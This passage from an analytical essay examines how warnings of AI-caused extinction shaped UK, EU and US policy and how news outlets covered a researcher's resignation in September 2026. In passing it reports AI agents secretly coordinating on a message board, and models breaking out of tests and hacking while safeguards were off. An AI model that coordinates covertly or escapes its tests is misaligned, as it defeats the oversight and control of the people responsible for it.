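The committee was more confident than its evidence justified that AI would not soon cause extinction. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly unlikely to do so within ten. Yet McLean had told it that scientists had no agreed warning signs even for smaller AI catastrophes, which the committee defined as causing more than 1,000 British deaths. Members relied partly on witnesses who said that systems at the time lacked important abilities. Stuart Russell, for example, said they could not make and carry out long-term plans, but he would not promise that solving this would take more than 20 years. In 2026, OpenAI agents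 organised themselves on a secret message board, which makes the earlier systems' lack of such abilities less reassuring.

How seriously politicians talk about extinction is a poor guide to how strictly they would regulate AI. Sunak had quoted the extinction statement but declined to legislate. The committee called the fear exaggerated but did not want the government to ignore catastrophes. It asked for mandatory safety tests of high-risk models and said that relying on voluntary promises from a few companies would be "naïve".

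The government published its reply in May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and Sunak lost power two months later. That left little time to see whether a change of emphasis would have helped people AI was already harming.

### Europe's law came first

In September 2023 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, also read out the extinction statement in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Bareis and colleagues cite this as a sign that the story of catastrophic AI was influencing policy decisions. But the statement gave von der Leyen another argument for a bill that was already in progress. She then asked lawmakers to finish the AI Act as soon as possible, and traced it to a promise she had made before taking office in 2019 (von der Leyen, 2023).

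The Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most of the draft concerned present harms. It banned some uses of AI, such as social scoring by governments, and set strict requirements for systems used in hiring, lending and policing. It also required people who published deepfakes to label them. The draft contained no special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

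National governments added provisions on general-purpose AI to their version of the EU's AI Act in December 2022. On 11 May 2023, nearly three weeks before the extinction statement, committees of the European Parliament approved duties for companies that develop foundation models, the large models on which other products depend. Both changes came after ChatGPT's release, and the second also came after the pause letter, but neither could have been a response to the statement.

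One important part of the law did come after the statement. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The final law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The possible dangers listed in the law's preamble include loss of human control and help with making weapons, but also harmful bias and discrimination.

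The extinction coverage may have made this category easier to agree on. But ChatGPT alone could also explain it, because lawmakers had built the draft around particular uses of AI and now faced a product with thousands of uses. Lobbying complicated the result further, as France, Germany and Italy tried in November 2023 to soften the rules for foundation models, partly to protect their own AI companies. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both of the previous year's public warnings, began chairing one of the groups that wrote the detailed code of practice, so he could reach officials without going through the press.

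Whatever the cause, the final Act added the new rules while keeping its earlier requirements for hiring, lending and policing, so lawmakers addressed both extreme risks and present harms. Kayser-Bril suspects that AI executives talked about extinction to protect themselves from this law. If he is right, the tactic backfired, because von der Leyen used their warning to argue for regulation.

### Both kinds of risk lose ground

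The direction changed again in February 2025, when France hosted a summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit, dropping the word "safety". The American vice president, JD Vance, told the other leaders that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration, even though it was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable and had little to do with extinction.

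In the same week, the European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Leaders were paying less attention to both present harms and existential risk because they hoped for economic growth and feared falling behind China. This suggests that the two concerns were not competing for a fixed amount of political attention. If they had been, present harms should have received more of it when leaders lost interest in catastrophe.

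Britain's safety institute is a partial exception. Sunak had promised that it would study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. Days after the Paris summit, the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute, and critics complained that the institute had dropped bias from its work. The government kept the work on severe risks and gave up work on a present harm. But this change came well after the warnings of 2023 and during a general retreat from regulation, so news about extinction is a poor explanation for it.

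American policy changed even more abruptly. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests and government agencies to guard against discrimination. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, removing protections against both near-term and long-term risks.

Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, attacked what he called a "doomer industrial complex". Open Philanthropy, his main target, told Fortune (2025) that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. That December, The Independent reported, Trump signed an order to "check" state AI laws and again asked Congress to ban state regulation. The order criticised a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. Although members of the administration might ridicule fears of extinction,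 their campaign against regulation also threatened rules on bias.

Lawmakers still acted on some present harms. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Teenage victims had told their stories in public, and the remedy was easy to explain. Walgrave and Van Aelst would expect coverage to have the most influence under these conditions, though the victims also spoke directly to politicians.

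California offers a more direct test of displacement. Debate about catastrophe did not stop the state from passing laws on present harms, though it may have taken up hearings and headlines. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who think the bill that the Center for AI Safety helped draft steered American debate towards speculative threats. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 but signed several laws against deepfakes the same month. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and within weeks he signed a law on companion chatbots.

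### Congress in 2026

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the American proposal that came closest to trading one kind of protection for the other. Their draft bill would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. In return, the federal government would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

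House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labour unions and consumer advocates also opposed it. A safety group thought it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). So people worried about either near-term or long-term AI risk could find a reason to dislike the draft.

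How much consumer protection the draft would have removed depends on which state laws it covered. Tech Times' headline refers to consumer protections, but the summary refers to laws on AI development. If the freeze applied only to development, a state could presumably still have punished an employer for using a biased hiring program. The draft appeared before the Hugging Face break-in and the extinction warnings of September, so neither can explain it. Trump had been asking Congress to override state laws since the previous year.

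There is better evidence that news reached Senator Bernie Sanders. In March his office drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Its findings begin with experts' warnings of catastrophe. On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, with up to 20 years in prison for breaking the ban. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before.

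Sanders explained his bill to ban artificial superintelligence by saying that "nearly every day, there is a frightening new story" about companies losing control of their technology. Few officials have linked a bill to news coverage so openly. But his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, also describes the incidents behind the stories, including the OpenAI agents' message board and the hacking that several companies had acknowledged. Those incidents might have led a senator to want the bill even if he had heard about them from the companies instead of the news. Sanders announced the bill before the wave of extinction coverage later that month, so that coverage did not cause it.

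Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra were due to give senators a private one-hour briefing on 16 September, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. If a senator later supports a ban, it will be hard to tell whether the briefing or the newspapers, which quote some of the same people, were the reason. Senators also had other reasons to act. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* noted that Americans had already been turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres.

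By then members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow, as Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but warned that doing so might not be quick. Voters were not pressing them to act quickly, since few people in Jain's poll had named AI as a top issue.

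The September warnings also came less than two months before the midterm elections. Walgrave and Van Aelst found that the news has little or no influence on politicians' agendas during election campaigns, when candidates flood reporters with their own messages. The lack of a new federal law by early December is therefore weak evidence of what the coverage might achieve outside a campaign. It is too soon to tell whether the warnings will displace action on present harms.

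Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the election results could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. If Congress writes a standard, it will have to decide whether states can keep their own rules on bias, deepfakes and chatbots. A law that overrode those rules in exchange for safety tests of the most powerful models would be the clearest case so far of attention to long-term risk displacing attention to near-term risk.

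## The extinction coverage of autumn 2026

Most of the people who warned senators about AI in September 2026 had been giving similar warnings for years. The resignation of a little-known researcher turned those warnings into a major news story.

### From X to the evening news

Reporters had already spent the summer covering AI agents that broke out of their tests. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their models' break-ins about a week apart, and both paused some testing while they added safeguards, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report in Fortune. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*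 (2026).

On 8 September, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sounded sensible in the press were afraid in private.

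In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before the posts appeared. If so, Coxon had given journalists an event that was ready to report, as the Center for AI Safety had in 2023, and newspapers were not simply picking up a story already spreading online.

Within 90 minutes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", Hubinger wrote, putting the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected similar statements from other researchers, including current employees of both companies. One of them, Anna Wang, who had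 worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, said the fear was common among her peers.

By the following night Coxon had explained himself to Anderson Cooper on CNN, and Hinton had told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a 10 percent chance of extinction was a reasonable estimate. On 13 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The next day ABC and NBC led their evening news with the danger from AI, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), an article for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters.

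The only detailed figures on the story's reach come from X. A PBS broadcast on 9 September, which the Minnesota station TPT carries online, reported more than 70 million views. Four days later paddo counted 169 million for the first post. AP wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people, but one person can account for several views. The post about AI killing everyone had far fewer views, 24 million when Zeteo reproduced it on 10 September. That was still about four times the 6.1 million for Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI over safety. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly 1 million.

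Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's warning spread further than Sharma's because Americans had since turned against data centres, and so against the AI industry. He also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Such a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence of how large the risk is. paddo gives more weight to the colleagues who agreed. The summer's break-ins had also happened since February, and nobody can separate the effects of these changes by studying a single episode.

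### How newsrooms told the story

The AP report, an explanatory article by Axios and Lichtenberg's analysis for Fortune all appeared in the week of the resignation and were based on much the same facts.

| Report | People quoted or cited | What it treated with caution | Present harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP, in Fortune | Coxon, Bernie Sanders and the UN human rights chief | Companies' own warnings, which sceptics see as promotion | The summer's break-ins |
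| Axios | Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano, with risk estimates from Hinton, Musk and Amodei | The estimates, which can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty" | Jobs, power bills and data centres, in the last sentence |
| Lichtenberg | Researchers who resigned, colleagues who agreed, and politicians | The idea that a warning's popularity makes it more credible | Data centres and electricity prices, as reasons for the public mood |

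None of the three articles quoted a named expert who thought extinction very unlikely. Research on climate news had suggested that reporters would pair each warning with an opponent once critics had organised, and critics of extinction warnings had been organised since at least 2023. The three articles do not fit that prediction, but they are too few to refute it. They also did not quote anyone whom AI had harmed.

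Axios explained the 10 percent figure by asking readers to imagine that Boeing's head of safety gave the next generation of aircraft a one-in-10 chance of catastrophe. The comparison explains why people outside the industry were alarmed. But Hubinger could not base his figure on tests and past crashes, as an aircraft engineer could.

Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (The Next Web, 2026) treated the argument more carefully than most coverage did. It explained that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, but had not called it fake. In his view, the pressure came from each company's fear that a less careful rival would get ahead if it stopped. The article also pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate. In the trade press, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks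 broad AI safety discussion* (2026) marked the uncertainty with the single word "hypothetical", applied to AI that improves itself.

Other headlines were less precise. Coxon had written about software, but TMZ's *A.I. Researcher Jacob Coxon Reveals When Robots Could Wipe Out the Human* (2026) referred to robots and implied that the article would say how much time was left. Weiss-Blatt had complained in Freethink about a 2023 headline on "Evil Superhuman AI Robots", so tabloid framing had changed little in three years. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mocked him, though it also reported that he would not profit from a rise in Anthropic's value. Readers of TMZ and Gizmodo would have formed opposite impressions of whether to take him seriously.

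### What Coxon did and did not say

In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the press had told the public that software had gained human-level awareness. He described Coxon's main concern as software that had "gone sentient" and was already improving itself. The reports of Coxon's posts and interviews contain neither claim. Coxon wrote that AI systems "will soon be" superhuman, and told CNN that he was scared by the idea of AI making itself more intelligent, not by what current models could do. The software would not have to be conscious for this scenario to happen, in which AI takes over the work of AI researchers and each system helps to build a better one until people can no longer keep up.

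*Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* (Hamiel, 2026) described Coxon's position more accurately and rejected it. Hamiel noted that superintelligence does not exist and saw no evidence for the rapid self-improvement that would produce it. The claim about evidence is too strong, because AI had become much better at speeding up AI research by then, as Axios noted, though a runaway version of that process is still a forecast.

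Critics had a stronger case about Coxon's experience. The Daily Wire, a conservative site, complained that national coverage left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic. AP's report did leave it out, and Fortune's headline on that report wrongly referred to "3 years of working at the lab". Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, as he told Axios the day after he resigned. His own phrase, three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", was accurate but easy to misread.

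That interview, published in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), contains a more important qualification. Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". This is much milder than his claim to millions of people that neither company was acting responsibly, and readers who saw only the posts would not have known about it.

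Coxon also told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still owned a stake in OpenAI. Bode may therefore be right that Coxon had already made "a small fortune", but accusing OpenAI of recklessness seems unlikely to have added to it.

### The case that the coverage missed present harms

Lennard's *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), published in The Intercept, focused on the executives who joined in after Coxon. Altman, Amodei and Musk had all urged a slowdown within a week. Lennard called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way" to avoid the harms AI already caused, whatever the executives believed. She found the timing suspicious, because people across American politics were uniting against data centres and schools were banning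 AI from classrooms.

The timing can also support the opposite reading. Lichtenberg used the same hostility to data centres to explain why so many people listened to Coxon. If he is right, anger about a present harm helped spread a warning about extinction, and it is not obvious why the warning would then have made that anger go away.

The company-interest argument had the same difficulty. Hamiel wrote that AI companies love doom because powerful AI attracts investors, and thought it telling that they had not tried to silence Coxon. But Lennard acknowledged that AI stocks had fallen, and Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reported that the laboratories were "in full panic" about public opinion and did not know how to promote the benefits of AI amid the horror stories. Amodei's response fits the theory somewhat better, because agreeing with Coxon's warning would do his company little harm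 if he did not accept the remedy. According to paddo, Coxon wrote that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei's essay of 12 September said that pacing AI did not mean halting training or technical progress.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, made a better argument about journalism because he assumed that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. He criticized the interviewers. When CNN asked how AI might kill everyone, Coxon pointed to the hacking by OpenAI's model. Ball thought the interviewer should then have asked whether Coxon had anything more. Nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had reached his number either.

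Coxon used evidence about an existing system to support a prediction about one that does not exist. An interviewer could have asked him to explain each step between a break-in and human extinction. Hamiel likewise advised people to ask anyone who predicts extinction how it would happen. He quoted a report by RAND, an American research organisation. Its researchers could not show in any of their scenarios that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction, but they "could not rule out the possibility". Hamiel thought such wording makes a remote possibility sound more likely than it is.

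Ball also objected to reports that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". He cited the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who said that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view "OpenAI did not have proper security measures in place". This makes the story about a negligent company rather than a dangerous machine, and reporters can investigate a company and regulators can punish it. Ball added that staff could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention, but people who fear a loss of control worry about exactly such lapses.

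Ball saw fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright violations and deepfakes as the dangers that needed urgent laws. He cited the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about existential threats can obscure such dangers even when nobody intends it. In a second essay, *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball called extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". That goes further than his first article, in which he doubted that the warnings were purely cynical marketing.

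Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, made the mildest version of the complaint. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he told Mills on 2 November (*Wharton's Mollick*, 2026), but he feared that existential risk was "stealing all the attention" from jobs and schools. He asked for close reporting on what was happening inside companies, not for less reporting on AI. He was shocked by how rarely workers and managers appeared in coverage, because "it's all tech people talk". Studies that counted sources in British and American newspapers had found the same imbalance years before Coxon resigned, so stories about extinction did not create it.

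Torres, a former member of the movement behind many of the warnings, had a different objection and listed seven questions that every journalist on the subject should be able to answer. The first was what TESCREAL means. It is an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres argues that these ideologies started the race to build superintelligence, and that their followers hope for a future in which "posthumans" spread through the universe. In Torres's view, even a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted would probably end the human species.

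Torres therefore agrees with Coxon that AI companies could cause human extinction but disagrees about how. Torres's position is not another argument for putting present harms first. Reporters can follow the advice to ask what a source believes, as Weiss-Blatt urged earlier, without accepting that so many researchers share one worldview.

### Complaints from the right

Some of the loudest criticism came from conservatives who showed little interest in biased algorithms or data centres. Graham's Fox News column, *Networks embrace their latest form of panic* (2026), accused the broadcast networks of doomsday reporting and likened it to earlier alarm about global warming. President Trump had already called the fear of extinction a "hoax". Two weeks after Graham's column, Gainor's *The AI apocalypse is the media's latest scare campaign. Don't buy it* (2026) blamed a "Fear Industrial Complex" of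 media, activists and politicians. Bonilla suspected the networks of campaigning for regulation that would protect the AI industry from competition. LeCun had voiced a similar suspicion about OpenAI in 2023.

The climate comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts climate science, and Hashim had used it to make the opposite point.

Fox's coverage varied. Bret Baier interviewed Coxon, who called AI possibly the most dangerous technology humanity had created and wanted countries to cooperate. According to Bode, Coxon also told the channel that Trump could make a good deal with China. The newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026), in *Fox News*, summarised 20 hours of the channel's programmes from the week to 20 September and complained that the channel's hosts had defended the AI industry and did not seem to understand the technology. The newsletter is openly hostile to Fox, and 20 hours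 is a small part of a week's broadcasting. From 2022 to 2024, existential risk made up a larger share of stories about harms in right-leaning outlets than in left-leaning ones, so the September columns may mark a change, or may only show that Fox's commentators differ from reporters on the right.

### Why others thought it was news

The best reply to the critics was that Hubinger's statement was news even if his estimate was wrong. Stanciuc said that the person responsible for the work had described its state on the record and without being asked. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport made the related point that warnings like Coxon's had precedents, but the colleagues' replies were more shocking.

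The South African newspaper The Citizen went beyond reporting the belief that AI could cause human extinction. Its editorial *AI insider warns humanity could be extinct by end of decade* (2026) warned that rogue AI could bring tragedy to power, transport and food systems unless people urgently reined it in. Radio Open Source was more modest in explaining why it covered the subject in *AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Its presenters admitted that the phrase in the title sounded "a little panicky", but said that when the builders of AI were arguing about how soon it might wipe out human life, "attention must be paid". They gave the programme to Ben Hurlbut, a life sciences professor they described as a wary observer of science, rather than to an AI researcher.

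In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, the physicist Davila Montenegro (2026) proposed a workable rule for such stories. Paying attention to an insider's warning is reasonable, but presenting a date as established knowledge needs much better evidence. To predict extinction by 2030, a forecaster has to argue that dangerous abilities will exist by then, that somebody will deploy them, that safeguards will fail and that nobody will survive. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Citizen's headline and TMZ both kept that word, but TMZ also promised to reveal "when", which made a possibility sound like an event with a known date.

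Other journalists examined the argument itself. On 18 September, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*, an episode of WNYC's *On the Media*, featured the *New Yorker* writer Joshua Rothman, who discussed how one story that maximises AI's power and another that minimises it can both mislead. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) wrote in the *Irish Times* that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers". Two days after the resignation, an AI reporter at *Fortune* (2026) similarly wrote that another doomsday post had left the public anxious and unsure what to do. Research on fear appeals suggests that leaving people without a clear response is a real weakness. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban and international cooperation, but most readers can do little about either.

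### Did 2026 repeat 2023?

Critics repeated, almost unchanged, three of the reasons people gave in 2023 for putting present harms first. They argued that talk of extinction distracts from other harms, that it serves the companies, and that nobody has evidence for the risk. The argument that superintelligence is decades away was much less prominent. Critics who disbelieved Coxon's date mostly attacked the whole scenario instead of offering a later date.

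The examples of present harm changed more. Lennard led with data centres and military AI, and Mollick with jobs and education. Biased decisions, the standard example since "Machine Bias", no longer came first. In 2023 a critic could contrast documented harms with speculation, but this was harder by September 2026, when people on both sides were citing the same break-ins as evidence.

It is not known whether coverage of present harms fell, because nobody has published a count of articles about either kind of risk for these months. The available evidence is views on X, one watchdog's 20 hours of Fox News and reports of which stories led the evening bulletins, none of which measures what editors left out. Mollick's remark about attention is an impression, as was Heaven's in 2023. A researcher could test Mollick's by counting weekly stories about deepfakes, data centres, job losses and biased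 programs before and after 8 September. Even a clear fall might be partly due to the midterm election campaign, which was also competing for space. One episode cannot establish a trend, particularly one that began with an unusual resignation soon after unusual break-ins.

The press was still covering extinction risk in November, but the form of the coverage seems to have changed. Bode was already describing the "tail end" of the news cycle on 24 September. The *New York Times* then published a podcast interview with Bostrom on 1 October and a magazine article featuring the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on 26 October. Torres cited both as evidence that the press was still giving people like them a platform. Christiano's lectures in Toronto led to more headlines in November. This sequence of daily news, then interviews and essays, then a brief revival roughly fits the issue-attention cycle,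 but three months without a count of the coverage is too little to tell a decline from a pause.
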